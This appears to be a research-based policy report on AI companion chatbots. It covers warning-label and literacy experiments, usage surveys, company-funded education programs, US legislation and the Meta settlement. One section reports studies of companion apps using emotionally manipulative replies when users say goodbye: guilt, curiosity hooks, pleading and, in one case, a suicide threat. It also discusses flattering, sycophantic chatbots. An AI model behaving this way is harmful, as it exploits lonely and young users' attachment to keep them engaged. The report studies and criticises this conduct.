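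Those who read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations, against 56% in the other group. With only 36 students, that difference means very little. The published figures are compatible with anything from a 27-point improvement to a 13-point deterioration. The clearer result was a bad one. Students who had read the longer text rejected 37% of the correct recommendations, and the others only 19%. Over eight puzzles, the text led the average student to accept about 0.3 fewer wrong recommendations and turn down about 0.7 more correct ones. (Ibrahim and colleagues cite this study for the idea that a false sense of understanding makes people rely on AI more, which its results don't show.)

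In a Paderborn University experiment described in TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, participants sorted geometric shapes with help from an AI whose advice got worse during the experiment. Similarly, encouraging them to distrust the AI did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. The equivalent mistake for a companion user would be to dismiss the chatbot's suggestion to call a crisis line along with its flattery.

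Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which a brief caution that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data made people less likely to over-rely on it, and a 2023 one by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to see an animation or a set of images about which health questions to put to ChatGPT, or neither. On a five-point scale, the average intention to ask it riskier questions was about 2.4 after the animation and 2.7 after the images, compared with 3.1 in the control group. Intention to ask low-risk questions didn't change. A good lesson should discourage only the riskier questions, as these did, although intentions are easier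 to change than habits.

Longer teaching may also help. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school for *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*. Pupils aged 13 to 15 discussed common faults in chatbot answers and practiced checking and improving their own questions. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had missed the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question to ask it, and half of these questions left out something important. Workshop pupils accepted 52% of the flawed questions, compared with 67% in the other group. When they did accept one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group.

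These are large differences for two hours of teaching. But the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 workshop pupils missed the test, so the groups may have differed for other reasons. As Clerc and colleagues point out, the workshop also didn't teach pupils to detect flattery or to decide when not to use AI at all, which are the skills that matter most with a companion.

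A side result of the study was that pupils' reports of how well they understood AI and monitored their own thinking did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot or how well they did. This should worry anyone who plans to evaluate lessons by questionnaire.

Older research on media literacy lessons, which teach people to analyze advertising, television and news, gives some hope for longer courses. Jeong, Cho and Hwang pooled studies of such lessons in 2012 and found that they helped on average and that courses with more sessions worked better. Unlike chatbots, the media covered in those lessons couldn't reply to the pupil.

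### Asking people whether a warning would work

Asking people what they think of a warning is a cheap and quick way to test it, and it produces encouraging results. Stanford's *Warning labels could curb young people’s social media use* describes an experiment on social media warning labels by Anna Grummon and colleagues, published in September 2026. The researchers showed 1,012 people aged 13 to 29 messages in random order, laid out as if on an Instagram page, and asked how much each one discouraged them from wanting to use social media. This self-reported rating is called perceived message effectiveness.

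Every warning beat the control message, by 0.32 to 0.62 on average, according to HealthDay (2026). Warnings about depression, anxiety and overall mental health did best. Most health warnings also beat a suggestion to take a break from the screen, which some platforms already show voluntarily. The exception was the addiction warning, which did no better than the break message. This result is mildly discouraging for campaigns about dependence on companions.

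The control message was about seat belts, so it would not be expected to discourage Instagram use. The warnings' higher ratings therefore show only that people could tell what the warnings were for. Such ratings are useful for choosing among several wordings, which was part of the purpose, but they are weak evidence of how much the warnings would reduce use. Grummon herself said that researchers need to learn more about how pop-up warnings change behavior.

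The gap that Ibrahim and colleagues found is a reason to take that caution seriously. Their stronger labels would have looked successful if the study had measured only whether people trusted the chatbot less. Four US states have passed laws requiring warnings on social media, and California's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Usage records from before and after that date could show whether young people's ratings predicted a change in use.

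### Who and what these experiments leave out

Nobody appears to have run a randomized trial that warns, reminds or teaches people who already use AI companions. Participants in the two large experiments had one brief conversation with a chatbot they had no attachment to. Guingrich and Graziano cite evidence that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular use to form. An attached user has more to lose by believing a warning and would probably resist it more. But someone who has read hundreds of a companion's replies may also recognize the flattery as soon as a label describes it.

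The effect of repeating a warning is also untested. Orchinik and Rand showed their warning once and measured attitudes right after the conversation, so it isn't clear whether people would remember it a week later. A daily reminder might sink in, as advertising does, or users might stop noticing it. The chatbot influence that a warning has to counter may grow over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares flattering chatbots with neutral ones and finds that talking to real people seems harder and less rewarding after continued flattery.

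The evidence on minors comes from children who read transcripts, solved science problems or rated labels. No researcher in these studies warned a child and then watched the child talk to a chatbot about a personal problem. Researchers have good ethical reasons not to give a 13-year-old a chatbot built to flatter. Those reasons don't apply to adding a warning to an app that a teenager already uses, provided that parents consent and someone monitors the risk that the researchers at UW-Milwaukee and Michigan State describe.

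A trial with real companion conversations and a later follow-up is practical. Guingrich and Graziano had people chat with Replika or play word games for 21 days, then checked on them four weeks after the study ended. By then, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. Showing a warning to a random half of the Replika group would also have tested the warning. But with about 45 people in each half, the comparison could have detected only a large effect, a d of about 0.6. A trial would need about 1,900 people in each group to detect an effect as small as the labels' d of 0.09.

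## Who uses AI companions, and whether they lack information

Most people who use AI companions know that they are talking to software, so a campaign explaining what a chatbot is would tell most of them nothing new. Many grow attached anyway. They seem less well informed about how far to trust a chatbot and about what companies do to keep them talking. The number of users is uncertain, because surveys of American teenagers give figures from 12% to 72%, depending on the question.

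### How many people use companions

The highest figure comes from Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. It surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reported that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily.

The survey described companions as "like digital friends or characters". The definition included role-play with characters from games or books, and general assistants such as ChatGPT if teenagers used them as companions. A teenager who had tried a cartoon character once for five minutes therefore counted as a user. Only 33% of the sample used companions for anything social, from practicing conversation to romance, and 46% saw them as tools or programs.

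Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) asked narrower questions and reports that 16% of teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. It surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17, according to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*. The survey by Robb and Mann also found that 12% of teenagers used companions for emotional or mental health support, though the two surveys differ widely on how many teenagers have tried a companion.

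RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the share of people aged 12 to 21 who had used a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year. Of those users, 63% had told no one. Part of the gap between RAND's figure and Pew's comes from age. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), the study behind RAND's announcement, found that the odds of such use were 3.65 times as high at 18 to 21 as at 12 to 14. The question is also broad enough to include someone who once asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam.

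Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 37% of 9- to 17-year-olds who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, which is about 32% of all children that age. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship. About one in five adults under 30 get emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

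| Survey | Who and when | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 Americans aged 13–17, spring 2025 | Ever used a companion, broadly defined | 72% |
| Pew Research Center | 1,458 Americans aged 13–17, fall 2025 | Emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| RAND | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21, November 2025 | Advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
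| Common Sense Media | 1,204 Americans aged 9–17, March 2026 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 32% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Companionship | 4% |

The share of people who have ever used a chatbot can also reflect where a company puts it. Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs (2025), in *Teens, Tech, and Talk*, surveyed 303 Belgian pupils in 2023, a few months after Snapchat added a chatbot called My AI to its app, which most of the pupils already had. About 70% had messaged My AI.

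None of these surveys measured dependence well. Of the companion users Robb and Mann surveyed, 6% spent more time with companions than with friends, which is about 4% of all the teenagers surveyed. A campaign aimed at the 72% of teenagers who had used companions would mostly reach people who have little to change.

### Why people start, and why they stay

Few teenagers start using AI companions to replace friends. Asked for up to three reasons, 30% of the users in that survey said companions were entertaining and 28% said they were curious about the technology, while fewer than 10% mentioned loneliness. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, cite an analysis of a Reddit community for AI companionship, which suggests that most members began such relationships unintentionally while using general assistants. This is another reason a warning never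 to start would be hard to follow.

Shi and colleagues also tested why people confide in an AI. They asked 1,951 people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to tell an AI or a stranger about it. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI, depending on the experiment. Those people expected slightly more emotional support from a human, so they weren't overestimating the AI's sympathy. They chose it mainly because they expected it to judge them much less. They also expected it to keep secrets better, a belief that the Character.AI sale gives campaigners good reason to challenge.

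In two of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to a five-minute text conversation with either an AI or another participant, regardless of which they had chosen. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The gap appeared whether people had first chosen an AI or a human.

The researchers conclude that AI support gradually redirects people away from human company. But judging by their group sizes, five minutes with a friendly stranger seems to have changed people's preferences more than five minutes with a chatbot. About 68% of the people assigned to the AI had already wanted one, so the share preferring AI rose by only about 2 percentage points. Among those assigned to a person, that share fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Some of these changes may be noise, because people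 often answer the same question differently the second time.

A longer test, which used the four-week trial with OpenAI described earlier, gives the researchers' conclusion stronger support. Daily conversations shifted participants' preferences toward AI and away from people, but only when the conversations became personal.

Attachment may also carry over from one chatbot to another. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 companion users talk to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week on, participants' views of it moved closer to their views of their own companions. The study included no newcomers, so it doesn't show how quickly they would grow attached. But it suggests that a user who gives up one app after seeing a campaign advertisement could soon feel much the same about another.

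In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for dependence in real conversations instead of asking people about it. They analyzed 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, checking for 14 behaviors linked to emotional over-reliance, such as users treating the chatbot as a genuine companion or letting it decide how they should feel about something. At least one appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, though in only 9.8% of users' messages. Signs of harm, such as distress or dependency, appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%).

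One of the 14 behaviors is sharing details of one's private life, which many people use a companion to do, so the 63.2% figure does not mean that most users are dependent. The chatbot also did not cause all the harm that Nguyen and colleagues counted. One man was already heartbroken because his wife had cheated on him, and the chatbot made things worse by asking his name when he told it about the affair. The donors were volunteers, and people with the most embarrassing conversations may have kept them private.

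In some of these conversations, a lack of information was not the problem. One woman's chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, and she replied that she couldn't afford one. Another woman said it made her sad to be confiding in an AI, because she felt she had nobody else. A campaign telling these women to talk to a person would have repeated advice they already understood and could not easily follow.

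### What users already know

People who are attached to an AI companion generally know it isn't human. For *Digital Companionship* (2026), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30. The interviewees formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had real human qualities. According to *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) named this state "dual consciousness", meaning that a person knows a chatbot cannot truly care but still feels connected to it.

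Teenagers also describe attachment to chatbots they know aren't real. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from people aged 13 to 17. One writer felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the writer knew it wasn't real. Another had a panic attack when they found the site down. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and distress, so the posts show that knowing a chatbot isn't real doesn't prevent these feelings, but not how common the feelings are.

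Some users are confused about what is real. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describes 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. Four had wondered whether they could one day share a reality with their companion, or firmly believed they could. One man briefly thought his companion had come into the real world to find him. The sample is too small to show how common this thinking is among users.

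Children know less about how far to trust a chatbot. Common Sense Media asked its 9- to 17-year-olds to mark statements true or false. Most (71%) knew that chatbots might use what people tell them for training, but only 35% rejected the claim that AI can tell true from false, and 32% rejected the claim that AI is responsible for what it says. Children who said they knew a lot about AI did only slightly better, at 37% and 38%. The item about truth is crude, because current models often recognize false statements, though not reliably. Even so, the answers suggest that a school lesson could teach many children something about checking a chatbot's advice.

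Better knowledge might also make chatbots less appealing. Tully, Longoni and Appel found in 2025 that people with lower AI literacy tend to be more receptive to AI, apparently because it seems more magical to them. If lower literacy causes the greater interest, explaining how chatbots work should reduce it. But the finding concerns AI in general, not companions specifically. The heavy users in the interviews were drawn to a companion's patience and constant availability, which would not change if they learned how it works.

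Users probably know least about what companies do with their conversations. Character.AI's terms in June 2025 gave it a perpetual and irrevocable license to use what people wrote, for any purpose related to the company. Robb and Mann think that teenagers are probably unaware of such terms, though they didn't ask. In their survey, 24% of teenage companion users had shared personal information such as their real name, location or secrets. A campaign could tell these users about the terms, which are probably new to them and relevant to what they type.

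### What companions say when users try to leave

Some companions send their own message when a user tries to end a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps by having a language model play the user. In 200 conversations with each app, the simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and two researchers classified the reply.

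| App | Share of replies to a goodbye that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish, a wellness app | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. In some replies, the chatbot tried to make the user feel guilty, while in others it hinted that the user would miss something, asked why they were leaving so soon, or described physically holding them back. Flourish's result shows that a company can offer a supportive chatbot without these tactics.

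The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six randomly assigned replies. People who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. Those whose companion replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. A guilt-inducing reply, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", kept people for 42 seconds.

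Curiosity explained much of the extra time after the hint, and anger explained many of the extra messages after all the manipulative replies. Enjoyment explained neither. In a sample of people who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. In a later experiment, manipulative replies made people more inclined to stop using the app. The tactics could therefore lose companies users, and a delay of a minute or so in one conversation doesn't show that they create dependence over months.

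Guilt had no measurable effect in this experiment, perhaps because participants had met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier. It may matter more to attached users. One woman in the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues read told her companion that she felt guilty for not making more time for it. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions and collected chat excerpts from most of them. The companions coaxed users into staying, claimed to need their care and begged for love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited participants partly through their public posts, so dramatic cases may be overrepresented.

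Some users may see these replies more often than they would see a campaign's advertisements. Someone who said goodbye once a day to an app that behaves like the average of the five would get about 34 manipulative replies over three months (0.374 × 91), each while deciding whether to log off. The Tips campaign gave the average American about 12 chances to see an advertisement in a typical quarter. But many users close the app without saying goodbye. In three sets of conversations that De Freitas and colleagues checked, only 12% to 23% included a goodbye, although longer conversations were more likely to have one.

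To counter these replies, a short advertisement could show the "one more thing" trick and tell viewers to close the app without answering. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Whom a campaign could reach

Nobody has measured which groups a campaign about AI companions would reach or persuade, so the following ranking is an inference from surveys and from campaigns on other subjects.

Parents are probably the easiest group to reach. They have no attachment to the companion, and many don't know that their child may be confiding in one. In the Common Sense Media survey, 44% of children said that no parent had talked to them about using AI safely, as did 34% of those who used AI every day. Only a third of the children whom a chatbot had shown something inappropriate told a trusted adult the last time it happened. But reaching parents does not guarantee reaching children. During the US anti-drug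 campaign, more parents reported talking to their children about drugs, but fewer children remembered such talks.

People who have never used a companion should also be fairly easy to persuade, since they have nothing to give up. They made up 28% of the teenagers Robb and Mann surveyed. But the benefit per person would be small, because most would never have become dependent, and an advertisement might make some of them curious. Casual users might also readily agree to use companions less, but most have little harm to avoid.

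Lonely or distressed heavy users are likely to be the hardest to persuade. Surveys link loneliness with heavy use. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it rarely or never. Among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, 16% would turn to a chatbot first to discuss their feelings, compared with 2% of the happiest. Of daily users, 42% said a month without AI would be hard. These figures don't show whether AI use causes loneliness or the reverse.

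Several findings support the inference that such people would resist a campaign. Most already know that the companion is software, they may have nobody else to talk to, and the product may plead with them when they try to leave. Kim and colleagues' transcript experiment also found that children who preferred the warmer chatbot were more stressed and anxious.

People who are hard to persuade by advertising can still be reached in other ways. McBain and colleagues found that young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had 1.89 times the odds of using chatbots for advice. Doctors therefore see some of the users whom a campaign would miss, and could ask them about their chatbot use. Chatbots themselves reach even more of these users. Among lonely children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 48% said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support,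 though it is unknown whether they followed that advice.

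## AI literacy programs now on offer and who pays for them

OpenAI has published a plan for teaching teenagers about AI, helped produce a course for teachers, and given money to youth charities. Most of this work teaches people to check a chatbot's answers and use it well. The company's published plans contain little about emotional attachment and no advice that teenagers use chatbots less. Pennsylvania and some charities do give that advice, but nobody appears to have measured whether families follow it.

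### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI's *A Strong and Safe Start with AI* (2025) proposes training for teachers, AI exercises within ordinary subjects, an Advanced Placement course on how AI works, and library evenings where parents learn to use parental controls. In one suggested exercise, a history class compares primary sources with an AI-generated summary of them. The exercise would teach pupils that a fluent summary can be wrong, which many children don't know.

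The plan does not mention emotional attachment, companionship or cutting down, although OpenAI researchers had worked on the four-week trial, published earlier the same year, that measured emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The plan would also bring in customers. OpenAI recommends that AI companies offer schools cheap tools, so that teachers have time to learn and gain confidence before using AI in class, and that districts draw up lists of approved products to speed up buying. It wants teachers to decide how quickly AI enters the classroom, and suggests that companies offer cheap licenses in exchange for researchers' access to anonymized usage data. It proposes to study only learning, but researchers could also ask pupils about loneliness and dependence in the same studies.

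In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with built-in protections and more parental controls. *Partnering with CodeAI to prepare the first AI generation* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a school program to go with it. CodeAI, which writes AI courses for schools, will work with OpenAI on the Hour of AI, an introduction meant for millions of students, and on a competition for high school students who build things with AI. OpenAI's experts will also advise CodeAI on its free year-long course. The announcement includes no budget or plan for measuring results.

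OpenAI's announcement includes one idea relevant to companions. The company wants students to learn that AI can add to the advice they get from parents, teachers and others they trust, but is no substitute for it. A lesson could make that specific, for example by having each pupil name the person they would call on a bad night, but the announcement doesn't propose such a lesson.

In January 2024, the nonprofit Common Sense Media announced that it and OpenAI would write guidelines and educational materials and pick out family-friendly versions of ChatGPT. Their first product was a free one-hour course for teachers, which covers the basics of AI, data privacy, ethical use and ideas for teachers' daily work (Common Sense Media, 2024). The organization reported promising early results from nearly a dozen school districts but gave no figures. Despite this partnership, its 2025 report on a survey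 of teenagers, by Robb and Mann, recommended that nobody under 18 use AI companions. The course came out before that advice, and its listed topics don't include emotional attachment to AI.

OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and wellbeing in EMEA* names 12 organizations that will share €500,000 in grants from the company, an average of about €42,000 each. Parent Zone in Britain will offer parents support with AI literacy, and FSM in Germany will develop tools for parents and teachers. Mental Health Innovations, also in Britain, will evaluate how chatbots direct people to crisis services. The evaluation may be the most useful of these projects for companion users, because the crisis interviews gave little sign that people act on such referrals.

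The OpenAI Foundation gave an unrestricted grant of $500,000 to the News Literacy Project, an American charity that supplies free classroom materials on misinformation. The grant was part of $50 million for 208 organizations (News Literacy Project, 2025). The charity's lessons cover false claims and AI-generated images, and one example it gives is misinformation in Google's AI search summaries.

### Money for research on teenagers

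OpenAI may improve the evidence more by funding research than by funding lessons. Its *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offers $5 million for independent studies of 13- to 17-year-olds, up to $1 million per project. The program focuses on social and emotional development, and researchers can propose to test AI literacy lessons or advice on healthy use. OpenAI planned to choose the projects by November 13, 2026, and wants a progress report from each in early 2027.

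A trial would need about 3,800 people to detect an effect as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues estimated for their warning labels. Paying each participant $80, the amount the deactivation trial paid for two weeks, would cost $304,000, less than a third of the largest grant.

OpenAI says it will judge applications partly on whether they can produce trustworthy findings, whether or not those findings favor AI companies. But a panel of its own experts and advisers chooses the projects, and it may prefer research that involves ChatGPT. Researchers must send OpenAI a final report but don't have to publish. Most academics will want to publish, but unwelcome results could still come out late or never, and outsiders would have no way to tell. The terms also don't include access to ChatGPT's usage records, which would show what teenagers did more reliably than their own reports.

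### Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta

Google's internet safety lessons, Be Internet Awesome, are the only large company program here that researchers have tested in a randomized trial. Pupils learned more, but their behavior did not measurably change. The lessons cover general online safety, not companions, so the trial raises doubts about the teaching method more than it shows whether AI literacy programs work.

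Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pay for an academy where the American Federation of Teachers, a union, trains teachers to use AI. The training may help teachers plan lessons and recognize a chatbot's mistakes, but it would reach companion users only if teachers also learned how to respond to a pupil who confides in a chatbot every night.

Meta's largest payment toward digital literacy may turn out to be a lawsuit settlement. The settlement, which also changes Instagram and Facebook, gives states far more money than any of these grants.

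### How the programs do on the four questions

The table applies the four questions drawn from the record of tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies. For AI companions, the main risk to name is attachment.

| Program | Who controls the content | Names the risk of attachment | Recommends less use | Independent measure of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan for teenagers | OpenAI | No | No | Proposed for learning only |
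| Teachers' course | Common Sense Media and OpenAI | Not a listed topic | Not a listed topic | None published |
| CodeAI partnership | CodeAI for its own course; shared for the rest | Only indirectly | No | None announced |
| Grant to the News Literacy Project | The charity | Not in the work it describes | The charity is free to | None announced |

None of the programs does well on all four. The grant to the News Literacy Project gives the charity the most independence, but the charity works on misinformation. A company can therefore fund honest, independent teaching about AI that leaves out the most important risk of companions. Tobacco companies benefited in a similar way from funding Life Skills Training. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose its partners for this reason.

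The comparison with tobacco is unfair in one respect, because cigarette companies could not honestly teach people to use their product well. Teenagers will encounter chatbots at school and at work, and learning to question them has real value, as the French workshop suggested. The closer comparison is with the alcohol lessons that van Schalkwyk and colleagues studied, which attributed the trouble to pupils' choices. OpenAI's plan calls for students to think critically and parents to supervise, but it barely covers how a chatbot's warmth or habit of agreeing keeps people talking.

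### The companies' own case

OpenAI argues that young people already use AI and that schools have fallen behind. It cites a survey in which only 16% of high school leaders said that all their students were learning the technical knowledge needed to understand AI. It also says that technology companies can't prepare young people alone, and that product safeguards aren't enough without education. The company is paying for both, and ChatGPT for Teens has default protections that work whether or not pupils learn about AI.

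Much of this argument is persuasive. OpenAI reported more than 800 million users in late 2025, an audience no health department could match, and it could show a teenager a message during a conversation. The charities it supports would have less money without it. But the argument lacks evidence that AI literacy protects anyone from attachment. Most companion users already know that the chatbot is software and grow attached anyway, and a teenager could pass every lesson on checking facts and still stay up until 2 a.m. talking to a character.

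### What Pennsylvania and the charities advise

The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *AI Companions* gives parents much of the advice that the company programs leave out. The state warns that relief from a companion could turn into dependency, and explains that these chatbots are designed to agree with their users. It advises parents to ask about AI relationships without judging, set limits on apps, work out when and why their child turns to the chatbot, and encourage the child to cut down gradually.

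Its warning signs are withdrawal from friends and family, loss of interest in hobbies, mood changes, falling grades and a preference for AI over people. All but the last are also common signs of depression, so they will point to many children whose problem has nothing to do with chatbots. That does little harm if the parent then talks to a doctor or school counselor, as the state suggests.

Two details in Pennsylvania's guidance for parents could work against it. It begins by reporting that over 85% of school-age children use AI and 73% use it for personal reasons, and figures like these can make a behavior seem normal. That risk is small unless parents repeat the figures to their children. The guidance also suggests that parents demonstrate safe use by trying a companion together with their child. This makes sense if the child already has one, but otherwise it introduces the child to the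 product.

The Jed Foundation, an American charity that works to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults, advises minors to avoid AI companions altogether. This is much clearer than advice about moderation, and a child who has never used a companion can follow it easily. It's less useful to a teenager who already depends on one, or who confides in the general assistant they also use for homework. Campaigners could give the Jed Foundation's advice to families whose children haven't started and Pennsylvania's to those whose children have, though nobody seems to have tested either piece of advice.

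### The bills in Congress

Congress has considered paying for public education about chatbots, but none of its proposals is yet law. The most direct is the *AI Warnings And Resources for Education (AWARE) Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Representatives Erin Houchin, a Republican, and Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. As introduced, the bill would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, 180 days to publish materials for parents, teachers and minors explaining how to tell safe from unsafe chatbot use, how chatbots collect data, and how parents can supervise their children.

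The bill defines chatbots broadly enough to cover both general assistants and companion apps, which is useful because people look for company from both. However, it provides no budget, advertising or evaluation. The anti-smoking campaigns that worked gave each person between 12 and 100 chances to see an advertisement. Materials on a government website mainly reach parents who look for them, and who are probably already worried.

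A House subcommittee forwarded the bill in December 2025, according to Congress Docket's *AWARE Act* (2025). The House then included it in the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, a package of child safety bills that it passed on June 29, 2026. The vote was 267 to 117, according to Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026).

One part of the KIDS Act would require the FTC to run a public awareness campaign on safe use of the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). The FTC could cover chatbots in that campaign but wouldn't have to, and the AWARE Act would require it only to make educational resources on chatbots available. Representative Guthrie's office's *KIDS Act One Pager* therefore overstates the chatbot provisions when it describes the package as establishing nationwide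 education campaigns on minors' use of the internet and AI chatbots.

The package also includes research and some rules for chatbot companies:

- The health department would study chatbots' effect on minors' mental health for four years and then report to Congress.
- The FTC would review how well the industry's own efforts to keep minors safe online work, and would report within three years.
- Chatbots would have to tell users whom the company knows, or should know, to be minors that they are talking to an AI system.
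- Chatbots would have to offer contact details for a crisis line in response to prompts about suicide.

The research is probably the most valuable part of the bill for anyone planning a campaign, but it would be slow. If the bill became law in early 2027, the health study could finish as late as 2031, long after today's chatbots had been replaced. The rule on crisis lines is weaker than it sounds because it is triggered by prompts about suicide and may miss the indirect hints that chatbots handle worst.

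The Senate has not passed the package. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and AI chatbots, and that several senators called the House package "toothless." The main dispute is over social media. Senators want a duty of care, which would legally require platforms to take reasonable care that their design features don't harm minors. The House version requires only reasonable policies and procedures against listed harms. Shortly before the midterm elections, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass its version by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported on October 9 that members of both chambers treated the duty of care as non-negotiable. The social media dispute is therefore holding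 up the materials on chatbots, and any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

A broader bill, H.R. 7151, would require the Secretary of Commerce to run a national campaign on AI. Congress Docket shows no action on it since its introduction on January 20, 2026. The Senate bill of the same name, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act* (2025), calls for a five-year campaign of television, radio and internet messages, with annual reports. The bill covers scams, deepfakes, personal data and jobs in technology, but not companions.

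The Senate bill has better measurement requirements than the AWARE Act. The Secretary would have to collect baseline data and track how many people the campaign reached and whether they engaged with it, adopted the recommended practices, and were satisfied with the materials. Only adoption measures behavior, and the department running the campaign would also evaluate it. The bill authorizes no new money. The government usually spent $65 million a year on Tips From Former Smokers, so a national campaign paid for from an existing budget would probably be too small to have a measurable effect.

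### The Meta settlement

The settlement with Meta could pay for a campaign of the right size. On August 26, 2026, state attorneys general announced a $17.1 billion agreement to settle claims that Meta designed Instagram and Facebook to addict young people and hid the harm. American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion, including a separate agreement for Texas. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a federal judge approved the deal with 29 states the day it was announced.

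Meta will pay its settlement with the states over ten years, and some of the money may never be paid. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that about $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and together paying the same amount. The remaining amount, roughly $12.7 billion, doesn't depend on rivals.

Massachusetts plans to use its share of a settlement with Meta, at least $366 million, for purposes including crisis services for young people, after-school programs, phone-free schools, training for doctors, and "digital wellness and literacy" (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes*, 2026). Some of the money will go into the state's general budget.

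A small part of Massachusetts's guaranteed annual payments would be enough for serious advertising. The Tips campaign cost about 19 cents per American per year. At that rate, a campaign for the state's 7 million people would cost about $1.3 million a year, less than 4% of those payments. Local advertising may cost more per person than national advertising, but the state could afford several times that amount.

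The states will decide whether any of the settlement money goes to a campaign about companions. The terms that Massachusetts lists cover Instagram and Facebook accounts and don't mention chatbots, although "digital wellness and literacy" is broad enough to include them. The tobacco settlement created one foundation to run a national campaign, but this one divides the money among states. Each could run its own program, and many of these would be too small or too different to evaluate together. An advantage of paying for programs this way is that Meta doesn't write the lessons or control their content.

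The attorneys general's settlement relies on restrictions rather than education. By default, Meta must limit teenagers to 120 minutes a day across the two apps, block their access from midnight to 6 a.m. and interrupt long sessions with pauses. An independent auditor will assess how well the protections work. The findings should also help in judging time limits on companions, though a video feed and a character who seems to miss the user may be hard to leave for different reasons.

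### Inform parents, or change the product

Many of these proposals combine education with rules for companies, and the policy dispute is over which to rely on more. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, favors informing parents and equipping them to supervise their children. Work from the Brookings Institution, another think tank, treats companions as hazardous products that need design rules or even recalls.

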